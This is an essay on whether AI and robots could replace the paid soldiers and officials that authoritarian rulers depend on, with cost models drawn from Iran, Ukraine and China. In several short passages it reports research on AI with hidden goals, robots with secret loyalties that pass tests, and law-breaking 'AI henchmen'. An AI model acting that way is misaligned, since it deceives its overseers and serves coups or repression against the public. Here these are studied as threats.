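Millions of people demonstrated in all 31 provinces in January, in the largest protests since 1979, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026). The government put them down with live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. It counted just over 3,000 dead, but Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000.

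The shah's army had given up while the treasury was full. In 2026 Iran's government was in serious financial trouble, and its forces' real pay must have fallen with everyone else's, but they killed thousands of people and kept it in power. Khomeini and his successor distrusted the army they inherited, so they built the Revolutionary Guards and a volunteer militia, the Basij, alongside it and chose members for their loyalty. The Guards own construction firms and other companies, and in recent budgets the government has given the armed forces crude oil to sell for themselves. Many of these men also had reason to expect revenge if the government fell. No oil strike stopped exports this time, as one had under the shah.

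These reasons are hard to separate. The Guards' companies resemble what Maduro gave his generals, so income still mattered, even if wages mattered less. But the profits go mostly to commanders, and ordinary guardsmen and militiamen did most of the shooting.

On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Senior clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him in March. No large part of the armed forces had changed sides by the ceasefire in April, although the war had cost the state far more than the protests had.

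### The intelligence curse

Some writers expect artificial intelligence to put many more governments in the position of an oil state. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine assume that AI will eventually do most work better and more cheaply than people. States and companies would then earn their money from AI and have little reason to pay for schools, health or wages, because educated citizens would no longer bring in revenue. Drago and Laine call this loss of interest in ordinary people the intelligence curse.

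Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average developed country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. According to one paper, the resource curse will have begun if taxes on AI companies push the company tax share towards those levels.

Morrison found in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* that higher total non-tax revenue, including oil and foreign aid, was associated with more stable governments. The effect does not seem to depend on anything peculiar to oil, so income from AI might have the same effect.

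But Morrison also found that dictatorships with more such revenue spend more on social programmes, whereas Drago and Laine expect them to spend less. They concede that the record is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still 109 per thousand in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom they quote, argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler with advanced AI could detect rebels early and would have less to fear.

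The government also might not control the income. Andersen and Ross showed that oil protected rulers only after they had taken the profits from foreign companies. An oil field cannot be moved, so a government can seize it and hire someone else to run it. An AI company can move its profits, staff and copies of its models to another country, though data centres and power stations are harder to move. It can also threaten to withhold its service from a government that taxes it too heavily. Governments have strong leverage too, since they can deny the company electricity, chips or permission to operate. Either side might win, but the ruler would have to negotiate.

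A government that raised most of its revenue from four AI companies would depend on four powerful taxpayers instead of millions of weak ones. If rentier theory is right, those companies would expect a say in how it spent the money. Their engineers might also have some power, as the Iranian oil workers did, at least until machines could do their jobs.

The income would not be secure either. Drago and Laine point out that AI cannot run out as oil can, but the profits can disappear if competitors offer something as good for less. When the oil price halves, an exporter still has a product that the world needs and few countries can supply, whereas a country whose AI companies fall behind might lose most of its customers within a year or two. If AI became cheap everywhere, most of the gain would go to its users, and the rent would move to whatever remained scarce, such as land, energy or chips.

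Beblawi's definition also requires the rent to come from abroad. A country that sold AI services to the rest of the world would qualify, but one that taxed AI companies serving its own economy would not, because that economy would still have to produce something. This difference matters less than it may seem, because Beblawi assumed that a productive economy needs a large class of productive people, whom the ruler must then consider. If AI did the producing, the economy could be productive without giving such people any power.

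The comparison between AI and oil is weakest on soldiers. The shah needed few taxpayers, but he lost his throne when his army would no longer fight for him. Maduro had to give his generals control of mines and imports to keep their loyalty, and the Islamic Republic needed thousands of men willing to shoot. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to take over the work of the army and the bureaucracy as well. Their most pessimistic conclusions depend on machines replacing soldiers and officials, which has not happened in any oil state.

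## Would machines that need no wages remove this danger to rulers?

No ruler has yet replaced an army with machines, so any answer rests on theory and on what unpaid soldiers have done in the past. *Automated enforcement* means surveillance, policing or armed force carried out by machines with few or no human staff. It appeals to rulers because it requires fewer paid employees. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 salaried employees when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. A program that reads people's text messages doesn't have to be paid, as a commentary from the think tank CNAS (2020) observed.

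### Fewer people to reward

Heather Roff, a researcher on military technology, wrote in 2016 on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that she expected authoritarian governments to want autonomous weapons for use at home, though most of the debate about such weapons concerned wars between states. In her view, a ruler who depends on violence has to satisfy the people who carry it out, and people are fickle and easy to corrupt. She argued that weapons linked to systems that track citizens' movements and messages would need no wages.

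Roff was drawing on selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and other political scientists developed from the 1990s. The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in who rules. The *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. In a democracy the coalition may be millions of voters, and it is cheaper to please them with roads and schools than with individual payments. In a dictatorship it may be a few thousand officers and officials, whom the ruler can reward with money, houses or mines. They stay loyal partly because a rival might leave them out of his coalition. The more people who could replace them, the less the ruler has to give them.

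Suppose a dictator takes in $1 billion a year and needs 10,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000. A rival could promise them all of the first year's revenue, or $100,000 each, but after that each would have only a one-in-ten chance of a place in the new coalition. If people value money a year away at 90 percent of money now, the dictator can match this offer by paying each supporter about $11,000 a year. That costs him about $110 million a year, and he can spend the rest as he likes.

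Now suppose machines let the dictator manage with 100 supporters from the same 100,000. The rival can still offer the whole $1 billion, now $10 million per supporter, so the dictator must pay each one about $1 million. His total bill falls only to $100 million. If just 200 people know how to run the machines, each supporter has an even chance of keeping a place under the rival, and the bill rises to about $182 million. In this example, needing fewer supporters saves the dictator very little even when they are easy to replace, and raises his bill when they are hard to replace.

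The same arithmetic may explain why rulers sometimes survive an empty treasury. If revenue halves, a rival who would inherit the same treasury can offer supporters only half as much. The ruler is in more danger when the rival has resources of his own, as Yeltsin had Russia's taxes and Kabila had foreign troops.

Roff thinks a ruler could use the machines not only to shrink the coalition he needs but also to frighten its members into supporting him, so that he need not reward them at all. She accepts that governments have always needed large bureaucracies, and that people may eventually rise up against permanent terror. But she argues that the past may be a poor guide, because nobody has yet seen a system of repression without people in it. Even if such a system worked only for rulers with foreign aid or plentiful resources, others would try to copy them.

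Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply similar reasoning to the whole state in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and public administration, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. A ruler could make such systems loyal to himself alone. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, because machines could do the strikers' jobs. He could eventually replace even his closest allies. In April 2025 they wrote that this would take AI far more capable than any then available. AI has since come much closer to that level in office work than in physical work, so clerks may be easier to replace than infantry.

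*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Even very cruel systems in the past needed human participation and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An army that goes home because it has not eaten is a crude example of this limit, which automated security would weaken. The limit could weaken without any ruler planning it, and the paper focuses on that possibility more than on a deliberate seizure of power. Those who kept people in these jobs might lose out to competitors who did not.

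### Lending, taxes, wages and obedience

Automation would leave lenders with much the same worries. They want to know whether a government can repay and whether anyone can make it do so. Savings on wages might reassure them that it can repay, but would not help anyone force it to. In 1788 many French investors wanted the Estates-General to meet because they did not trust the king to borrow responsibly without supervision. A ruler whose machines could disperse any crowd of angry creditors would have even less reason to repay, so lenders would probably charge him higher interest or refuse to lend.

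Machines that need no wages would make the government less dependent on tax collectors. Software that compared land records with harvests and bank accounts could have caught the Ming gentry who handed in old registers as if they were new. China has tried similar software on its own officials. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a system called Zero Trust that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The software apparently worked, but local governments still needed the officials it caught, and they began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was monitoring.

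However, better software cannot tax a failed harvest, and it would not have settled who was entitled to Russia's taxes in 1991. It also would not have pumped the shah's oil while his workers were on strike. Robots that could do the oil workers' jobs would have helped him much more, though a state with such robots might get its income from them, as other states do from oil.

The simplest effect is a smaller payroll. In the earlier example, a government pays only its troops, at 15 a month, while its unpaid tax collectors go home and its income falls to 10, so it loses 5 a month. If machines replace the troops and the remaining technicians cost 3 a month, it gains 7 a month before it pays for power and repairs. The ruler can then default on everyone else indefinitely, because he no longer has to keep the rest of the state running to pay his guards.

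Machines might change obedience even more, because soldiers often refuse orders for reasons other than pay. There is no sign that the French Guards were owed wages when they changed sides in 1789, and the shah's conscripts deserted while he still had billions in reserves. Machines without families in the crowd would have protected both rulers better than a pay rise, but would not have made either ruler more willing to kill. Louis told his Swiss Guards to stop fighting, and the shah was unwilling to order a much larger massacre.

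The machines may obey someone other than the ruler. A general who plans a coup with 10,000 soldiers has to persuade enough of them to join him and the rest to stay in barracks, but he would not have to persuade machines that he controlled. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. They also warn that developers could build secret loyalties into military robots, which would pass every test and later act for somebody else. Researchers have already built experimental AI systems that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Robots running copies of the same program would all share the flaw, whereas a disloyal captain may serve alongside loyal ones.

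Some machines might also refuse orders by design. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, distinguishes AI agents that serve their principal only within the law from "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that benefits the principal and they can get away with it. It proposes that the law require government agents to be law-following, and warns that there may be a market for henchmen. This safeguard would be weaker in a dictatorship, since the ruler can usually change the law. The safeguard might matter most in a disputed succession. In Venezuela in 2019, both Maduro and Guaidó claimed to be the lawful president, and a machine built to obey the law would have had to choose between them.

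If machines replaced soldiers completely and the ruler kept control of them, running out of money would no longer lead to mutiny. The machines would offer much less protection against a commander who wanted to rule, and they might make a coup easier.

### The people behind the machines

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI has given autocrats extraordinary powers of surveillance, but they still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. This is a good reply to those who think cameras have already made dictators safe, but it would not apply to a force with no human members.

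Iran's experience supports Lian's view of present systems. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, women kept defying the rules, and the cameras did not keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026. The government needed armed men to do that. A camera can record a woman's face and software can send her a fine, but somebody has to enforce the fine if she ignores it.

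Anastasopoulos and Lian also doubt that AI can reliably pick out future rebels, because threats are so rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat and a program is right 99 percent of the time. In a city of a million people, it will catch 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag 9,999 others. If police officers check everyone it flags, the government needs a large staff again. If machines act without checking, they will punish about a hundred innocent people for each rebel and probably create new rebels.

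They conclude that better AI cannot solve this, which seems too strong. A program that was right 99.99 percent of the time would flag only about 100 innocent people in the same city, which many dictators could tolerate. They argue more persuasively that people change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for, and that officials feed it false data to please their superiors. But all of this concerns finding hidden opponents, and a government that faces a crowd in the main square already knows where its opponents are.

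A surveillance system also needs people to operate it, and they may have purposes of their own. In 2022 depositors in Henan, a province in central China, tried to travel to protest after losing access to their savings in rural banks. Local officials reportedly switched the depositors' pandemic health codes to red, which barred them from travelling. The system worked well against people who were owed money, but Beijing had approved it for disease control and the officials used it for something else.

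Gunitsky, who developed his argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, thinks rulers who replace their henchmen with machines will come to depend on a few engineers. He compares these engineers to Rome's Praetorian Guard, which was meant to protect emperors but eventually sold the throne. A ruler cannot judge the engineers' work, and they could delay a warning or switch off a camera feed during a revolt without his noticing. However, one prominent AI researcher Gunitsky spoke to expected the systems to run themselves soon. If they do, this objection will be much weaker.

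Russia has already treated IT specialists as hard to replace. When they began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government excused them from conscription, subsidized their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. It later excused them from mobilization too. Gunitsky explains that a regime can't tell in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep all of them happy. Doing so would reduce the savings from using machines that need no wages, but probably not by much, since even a large group of engineers is smaller than an army.

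Many rulers would also have to rent their systems from abroad. The United Arab Emirates is building a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate. In June 2026 an American export order barred all foreigners from using the AI company Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month. A ruler who needed such models to run his police would be in a position rather like Najibullah's in 1991, when Moscow and Washington agreed to stop sending weapons to Afghanistan.

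### What governments had automated by late 2026

By late 2026 governments had automated much of their surveillance and some office work, but very little of their use of physical force. Gunitsky reports that some newsreaders on the Russian state network RT are not real people. RT's head, Margarita Simonyan, said with approval that they needed no salary and that the police would never search their homes. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace about half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Both statements describe plans, and a ministry can automate half of its operations without dismissing half of its staff.

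Governments can also use AI to control the officials they keep. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to use it to root out bureaucrats who work slowly on purpose, leak documents or refuse to cooperate. Such surveillance might have helped Gorbachev against managers who were stealing state property. It is less useful against unpaid men, because a ruler who reads his officers' messages may learn early that a garrison is planning a mutiny but still needs other troops to stop it.

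American police forces have bought robots, mostly for observation. Lawfare lists Los Angeles, Houston, Honolulu and Miami among the cities where police have used robot dogs, some of which can open doors. New York deployed a 400-pound, cone-shaped robot with a 360-degree camera and 16 microphones, and about a dozen other departments use the same model. These machines are only partly autonomous and could hardly disperse a crowd.

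Armies have gone further because they are fighting each other. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with remotely controlled ground robots and drones and no infantry. After a person chooses a target, some Ukrainian drones can also follow it by themselves for the last stretch of the flight. These machines keep soldiers out of danger, but the state still has to pay the pilots, mechanics and drivers that a drone unit needs. Controlling a city's inhabitants is also a different task from destroying a trench, and no government is known to have put down an uprising with machines alone.

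Partial automation could still help a ruler a great deal. An anonymous reader replied to Roff that riot robots might need many human operators at first, but fewer than the police they replaced. The operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, safe from the crowd, where software would record everything they did and a few armed loyalists could guard them. Even Mobutu seems to have gone on paying his personal guards when he could not pay the rest of his army, so a ruler who needed only several hundred operators and guards could probably pay them in almost any crisis. But they would know how much he needed them and might demand far more than a soldier's pay.

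### Replacing men who still have guns

Before a ruler could rely on machines, he would have to introduce them into an army that might object. The closest evidence comes from foreigners, whom rulers have long recruited to replace soldiers they do not trust. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, makes the same comparison, arguing that rulers have often chosen enforcers from a different ethnic group than the people they police and that autonomous weapons would let them do so on a larger scale.

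*Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies* (Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl, 2025) examines foreigners who joined a country's regular forces between 1948 and 2015. It excludes mercenaries and private contractors, who remain outside the normal chain of command. Mutinies became more likely after a government began to recruit foreigners. The paper argues that local soldiers see the newcomers as competition for pay and promotion, and as a sign that the government means to replace them.

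Once the foreigners were in place, they seemed to have a calming effect. Civil wars and wars between states were associated with mutinies only in countries that had no foreign recruits. The researchers think this is because foreigners take over some of the tasks that drive local soldiers to revolt. Two of the researchers had earlier found that foreign recruits also help autocrats guard against coups and popular uprisings.

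Machines might follow the same pattern. Soldiers who kept their jobs might be glad if robots faced the crowds, but soldiers would also have good reason to resent a policy meant to make them unnecessary. That resentment could well be greater than it was with foreigners, because a government that recruits a foreign battalion usually keeps most of its own army, whereas the main attraction of automation is that the government can stop paying people. But a robot does not compete for promotion, and soldiers may welcome new equipment for years before they realize what it is for. Research on foreigners suggests that a transition is dangerous, but we cannot tell from it how dangerous this one would be.

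A ruler could reduce the risk by introducing the machines slowly, giving them the least popular duties first and letting the army shrink as men retired. He could also equip his most trusted guards first, though this might provoke the other units. Research on ethnic armies, which Escribà-Folch and colleagues cite, has found that officers sometimes launch a coup to stop a ruler from filling the army with his own ethnic group. Officers who expected machines to replace them would have a similar reason to act while they still had troops.

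### Could a bankrupt ruler afford the switch?

A ruler already in fiscal crisis would find it almost impossible to replace his soldiers with machines gradually. He would have to pay for the machines while he still had the soldiers, and he would need to settle the soldiers' arrears to dismiss them safely. In South Sudan, unpaid men may stay in the army partly because they hope for their back pay. If President Kiir dismissed them without paying it, they would have less reason to wait, and many would keep their guns. The Ming court dismissed its mounted postal attendants to save money, and they became cavalry for the rebels.

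Machines would also save the least for the governments with the least money, because those governments pay their soldiers so little. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and does the work of five soldiers. If each soldier earns $40 a month, as one of Assad's men said he did, the robot saves $2,400 a year in wages and takes almost 21 years to pay for itself, even if it never needs repair. If each soldier earns $2,000 a month, it pays for itself in five months. Governments that pay their soldiers late spend even less on them, so they would save less by replacing them.

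Rulers do not buy protection only to save money. Gunitsky notes that in 2011 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi paid an American businessman's company half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. Paying Assad's whole army $40 a month per soldier would have cost about the same over eight years. Abu Dhabi could afford the battalion because it had oil money and no fiscal crisis.

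A ruler without such money would need credit, but suppliers of military robots would probably want hard currency in advance from a government that had stopped paying its troops. He might offer them a mine or an oil field, if he had not already given it to his generals. Otherwise he would need a foreign patron, as Najibullah did, and the patron could later decide he was no longer worth the expense.

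The rulers best able to automate are therefore those who can still pay their soldiers. By 1991 it would have been too late for Mobutu, even if the machines had existed. The shah could have afforded them in 1975, but he had little reason then to think he would need them.

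## What an automated force costs to run, and what happens when the money stops

A ruler might buy an automated force in good years, as the shah could have done, and then lose his income. He would owe the machines no wages, but he would still need money every month for electricity, computing, spare parts, replacements and technicians. Failing to pay these bills might be as dangerous to him as missing a payroll, or the bills might be so small that he could pay them first and let everyone else go unpaid.

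### What the bills consist of

Most weapons cost more to run than to buy. Operating and support make up about 70 percent of an American weapon's lifetime cost, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office. The rest is development and purchase. The 70 percent includes pay for crews and mechanics, fuel, maintenance and upgrades, so the share should be lower for a machine without a crew. American weapons also tend to stay in service for decades, which adds to their running costs.

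The cost of running an automated force is hard to predict. Of the 36 weapon systems the Pentagon reviewed in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, 14 had expected running costs at least 25 percent above the latest independent estimate or at least 50 percent above the original one. GAO also followed up on the Army's earlier review of a remotely operated gun mount. The Army had not finished installing a software update that would fix one of the mount's main maintenance problems and save more than $130 million over about 30 years.

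Energy is probably a minor expense. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, cost roughly $30,000 when it was new and draws up to 700 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering it day and night costs about $50 a month, or $3,000 over five years. Cooling and the rest of the server might double that.

AI chips fail fairly slowly. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in the chips or their memory interrupted a 54-day AI training run on 16,384 H100s about 220 times. That is about 0.75 percent of the chips a month, and some presumably worked again after a restart or repair. Even if every fault had been permanent, at that rate half the chips would still have worked after more than seven years without replacements.

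Cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years. In 2025, Amazon cut the period for some servers from six years to five because AI was advancing quickly. These periods reflect how soon chips become uncompetitive as well as how soon they break. A ruler who wants to monitor his own capital city can manage with old chips.

### Prices and losses in Ukraine

Machines used in combat don't last nearly as long. The cheapest attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using the drone's camera. They cost around $500 each by common estimates. Small Wars Journal gives prices of $3,000 to $5,000 for several larger Ukrainian models, and Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost* puts drones that can strike deep inside Russia at $110,000 to $300,000.

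Ukraine's commander-in-chief said that each side was using 4,000 to 5,000 FPV drones a day, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces hit Russian targets worth US$20 billion* (2026). At $500 per drone, that would cost each side $60 million to $75 million a month. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukraine's monthly use rose from about 10,000 drones in 2024 to more than 200,000 in 2025, a higher figure that may include other types of drone.

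Most of these drones are effectively ammunition, since an FPV drone destroys itself when it hits its target. A ruler would use up patrol robots far more slowly in a quiet city. But his opponents could also buy $500 drones and use them against robots that cost far more.

Drones also need a large staff. At the start of 2026 Russia had 80,000 soldiers in drone units and planned to have 165,000 by the end of the year, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in Forces News (2026). If those 80,000 launched 4,000 to 5,000 FPV drones a day, there were 16 to 20 soldiers for each daily launch, though the units also had other work. These soldiers may have little power to demand higher pay, because a crew can learn to fly some of the cheaper drones in a week to a month. A ruler could replace such pilots much more easily than the engineers who maintain his software.

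### An invented comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A government pays 100,000 soldiers $300 a month each, for a monthly payroll of $30 million. It could replace them with 20,000 machines at $20,000 each, a total of $400 million. Energy, upkeep and technicians for the machines cost $7 million a month. The government must also replace the machines it loses, and that cost depends on the *loss rate*, the share of machines that break down or are destroyed each month.

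| Monthly cost ($ million) | At a 2% loss rate | At a 10% loss rate | Mostly paid in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1 | 1 | Local money |
| Technicians and operators | 2 | 2 | Local money |
| Computing and communications | 1 | 1 | Hard currency |
| Spare parts | 3 | 3 | Hard currency |
| Replacement machines | 8 | 40 | Hard currency |
| **Total** | **15** | **47** | |

If λ is the loss rate, the machines cost 7 + 400λ million dollars a month. They cost the same as the soldiers when λ is 5.75 percent, and less when it is lower.

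This calculation leaves out the original $400 million purchase. If the government spreads that over five years without interest, it pays another $6.7 million a month, and the break-even loss rate drops to about 4.1 percent.

The result also depends heavily on upkeep. If 2 percent of the machines are lost each month, a machine lasts 50 months on average. If running costs made up 70 percent of its lifetime cost, as they do for American weapons, they would come to almost $19 million a month for the whole force instead of $7 million. Replacements would bring the total to nearly $27 million a month, and the government would save very little.

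Rebels could cheaply raise the loss rate from 2 to 10 percent by destroying another 1,600 machines a month. If one FPV drone in five destroyed its target, this would take 8,000 drones, costing about $4 million. The government would have to spend $32 million to replace those machines.

### When the parts stop

If the government runs out of money and stops buying parts and replacements, its monthly bill at a 2 percent loss rate drops from $15 million to $4 million. If the monthly loss rate λ stays the same, the share of the force still working after t months is (1 − λ)^t. Half the machines remain after about 34 months at 2 percent, and after less than 7 months at 10 percent.

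| Time without parts or replacements | Machines left at 2% | Machines left at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 18,600 | 13,800 |
| 12 months | 15,700 | 5,600 |
| 68 months | 5,100 | 15 |

About three and a half months after his Soviet support ended, Najibullah had lost all his forces north of Kabul and was hiding in the UN office. A machine force losing even 10 percent of its strength a month would still have had more than two thirds of it by then. Dostum changed sides because he expected the money to run out, which machines would not have done. Assad's army, weakened by years of poor pay, dissolved within eleven days of the rebels' attack.

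Over longer periods, a human force withstands a loss of funding better than an automated one, because unpaid soldiers can find other income, as they did in Zaire and Russia, while robots cannot earn money for spare parts. Mobutu still had an army of sorts for most of the 68 months between his paratroopers' first mutiny over pay and his fall.

Assuming a constant loss rate probably underestimates how many machines would be lost. Once a garage has no spare parts, a worn bearing that would have cost a few dollars to replace can put a robot out of action. Technicians can slow the decline by stripping broken machines to repair others, but if they are unpaid they may sell the parts instead, as Zairean soldiers did. The loss rate would also jump if people began to attack the machines, which is more likely when a government is visibly short of money.

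Even a rich government can let its machines decay. Only one in four American F-35 fighters was fully mission capable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, although many of the others could presumably still fly some missions. Officials told the auditors that the services had prioritized buying more jets over building the capacity to repair them. They thought fixing the problem could cost $13.7 billion over five years.

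The whole force could also stop at once if it depended on a foreign satellite network or a remote AI model and the supplier cut off access.

### What a ruler can seize and what he must import

A bankrupt government can take electricity and labour from its own people by ordering a power station to supply the police data centre before homes and hospitals, and by conscripting technicians. This is easier in places with their own hydropower. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) points out that Yichang, one of the first two Chinese cities that the computer company Lenovo chose for an AI system to manage city services, has plenty of hydropower and therefore cheap energy for computing. It is harder for a country that burns imported fuel, and even a dam needs workers and spare parts.

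Chips, batteries and motors are harder to seize because most countries have no factories that make them, so the government has to buy them abroad with hard currency. In the invented example, the machines cost $12 million a month in hard currency at a 2 percent loss rate and $44 million at 10 percent. The soldiers cost $30 million a month, but the government can pay them entirely in money it prints, even if inflation then cuts their real pay.

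At a 2 percent loss rate, the machines would cost $144 million a year in hard currency. That is 11 percent of what Zaire earned from copper and cobalt exports in 1990, but 76 percent of what it earned from them in 1993. At 10 percent, they would cost $528 million a year, more than those exports brought in during 1992. A ruler in Mobutu's position could have afforded the machines before his crisis but would have struggled to keep them running during it.

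Countries that make their own machines are in a much better position. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year and says that component production has moved to Ukraine. But Ukraine needs money to use that capacity. Its industry made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, which expects output to double in 2026 only if foreign funding continues. In that respect, Ukraine's drone force depends on foreign backers, as Najibullah's army did.

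Even a government that can pay may face a higher price when it most needs the product. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes how SpaceX and the Pentagon negotiated during the war with Iran over the subscription used to control American drones, and how the cost of each drone doubled while the fighting continued. If the price of replacements doubled in the invented example, the machines would cost $23 million a month at a 2 percent loss rate, and the break-even loss rate would halve to just under 2.9 percent.

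Severini doubts that governments could solve this by nationalizing the supplier, because the supplier's value lies in its ability to keep innovating, and its staff could leave. This is a good argument when an army faces another advanced army, but it applies less to a ruler whose opponents are mostly unarmed. He could keep using old software for a long time, though he would still need someone to fix it when it failed.

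### Chinese surveillance under local debt

China shows how a government handles its surveillance bills when money is short, though it is not bankrupt and makes most of the equipment itself. Its local governments pay for most public services, including much of the policing, and used to raise a great deal of money by selling land. Income from land sales fell from 8.5 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.87 trillion in 2024 (Pei 2025, *Broke But Not (Yet) Bankrupt*) and was still falling in November 2026 (Cheng 2026, *China's Fiscal Revenue Returns to Growth, but Spending Remains Weak*). Beijing can help, but interest payments already take 19 percent of the central government's general budget (Ma 2026, *China's debt interest costs are soaring*).

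Local governments increased spending on education by 20 percent between 2019 and 2023, but spending on domestic security by only 5 percent. They cut security spending slightly in 2020 and 2021, which surprised Pei. Spending on community services, such as sanitation and the upkeep of public infrastructure, fell by 17 percent. Beijing's official priorities are people's basic livelihoods, salaries and the government's operating expenses, but some civil servants have had their pay cut or delayed. Township officials in Shandong reportedly received only 70 percent of their salaries, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Local Governments Turn to Predatory Revenue Tactics*.

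China's surveillance equipment was fairly cheap compared with the rest of its security budget. Analysts estimate that the authorities spent 300 billion yuan on the first generation of cameras and other hardware in the mid-2010s, according to *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026). Spread over ten years, that is 30 billion yuan a year, or about 2.4 percent of what local governments spent on domestic security in 2023. The estimate leaves out electricity, repairs and staff. It is also uncertain, since ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* found only 14.3 billion yuan of purchases linked to one large programme, Sharp Eyes, though the procurement notices it used were probably incomplete and ended in May 2020.

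China still relies on people as well as cameras. *The Sentinel State* (The Diplomat, 2024) gives Pei's figures of about 2 million uniformed police and perhaps 100,000 agents in the domestic security service. At the Stasi's ratio of secret police to population, China would need 8.4 million agents. It manages with far fewer partly because it has informants, and *Inside China's citizen spy network* (WBUR, 2024) puts their number at up to 16 million. Pei, whom Weber quotes, says their work is often unpaid and thinks the system could not function without them.

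Automation would therefore save China less than the number of informants suggests. It might save even less elsewhere because, as Pei told the China Leadership Monitor, a foreign government can buy Chinese cameras but not the Communist Party's network of volunteers. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, agree that Chinese control rests on a dense network of human intermediaries. But they worry more about governments without such a network, which can now buy ready-made systems they could never have built. Those governments would also have to keep buying parts and updates from abroad.

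Weber expects China to move towards a system with few people that relies on drones, driverless vehicles and humanoid robots. Police in Hangzhou introduced one such robot in March 2025. For now, robots may identify suspicious behaviour but not arrest anyone, and they must be taken out of service for charging and maintenance. Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, describes the use of AI in Chinese policing as a way to work around a fragmented bureaucracy rather than restructure it.

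The old cameras are wearing out after years of humid summers, and new models with AI can cost up to three times as much. Many local governments have kept the old cameras and replaced only the servers behind them, which also reduces their cloud computing bills. Budgets in the 12 tenders that Olcott describes ranged from just under 1 million yuan to about 10 million per district. One town in Sichuan set aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras and their software, or about $760 per camera.

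Some local governments have paid late or not at all. In 2024 Hikvision, China's largest video surveillance company, announced it was leaving five contracts in Xinjiang, the region where the state has used surveillance most heavily. A person with direct knowledge told Olcott that payment problems prompted the decision. American sanctions on Hikvision over its work there may have been a second reason.

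Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists customers' reduced ability to pay among the company's main risks. In 2024, its foreign sales and newer businesses together brought in more than its main business in China for the first time. The pressure seems to have eased, as the amount customers owed the company fell by 19.1 percent in 2025 (Li, 2026). Either customers paid their debts or the company sold less to those who paid slowly.

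Chinese police who are short of money have found other ways to raise it. *Local Fiscal Constraints and Grassroots Stability* (Greitens 2025) describes how officers from Shunde, in the south, travelled almost 1,000 kilometres to Wuhan in 2023, detained 25 employees of a social media company and made them transfer 300 million yuan. The officers accused the company of running an illegal casino, which it denied. Beijing has since launched a campaign against policing for profit. Cameras can help the police collect traffic fines, but they are unlikely to lead to seizures like this by themselves.

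### Could a ruler pay for the machines first?

The Chinese figures suggest that most governments could keep paying for surveillance even in a bad year, but a force that has to fight can become unaffordable if it loses too many machines. In the earlier example of a government in default, troop pay was 15 a month, and income fell to 10 once the unpaid tax collectors went home. If machines replaced those troops at the costs in the table, they would cost 7.5 a month at a 2 percent loss rate, leaving the government 2.5 and allowing it to carry on indefinitely. At a 10 percent loss rate they would cost 23.5, more than twice its income. The government could sustain a loss rate of at most 3.25 percent, and only if it could convert enough of its income into hard currency.

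A ruler could also keep a smaller force. At a 2 percent loss rate, 2,000 machines would cost $1.5 million a month, and 10,000 human guards at $300 each would cost $3 million. Most governments could raise either sum in a crisis, so the savings from automation hardly matter for a small palace guard.

A ruler with an automated force would still have to pay some people besides his own technicians. He would need the workers who run the power stations, the telephone network and the port where the parts arrive, much as the shah needed his oil workers. He could use the machines to force them to work, but he could not easily make them work well, and they could easily sabotage a power station.

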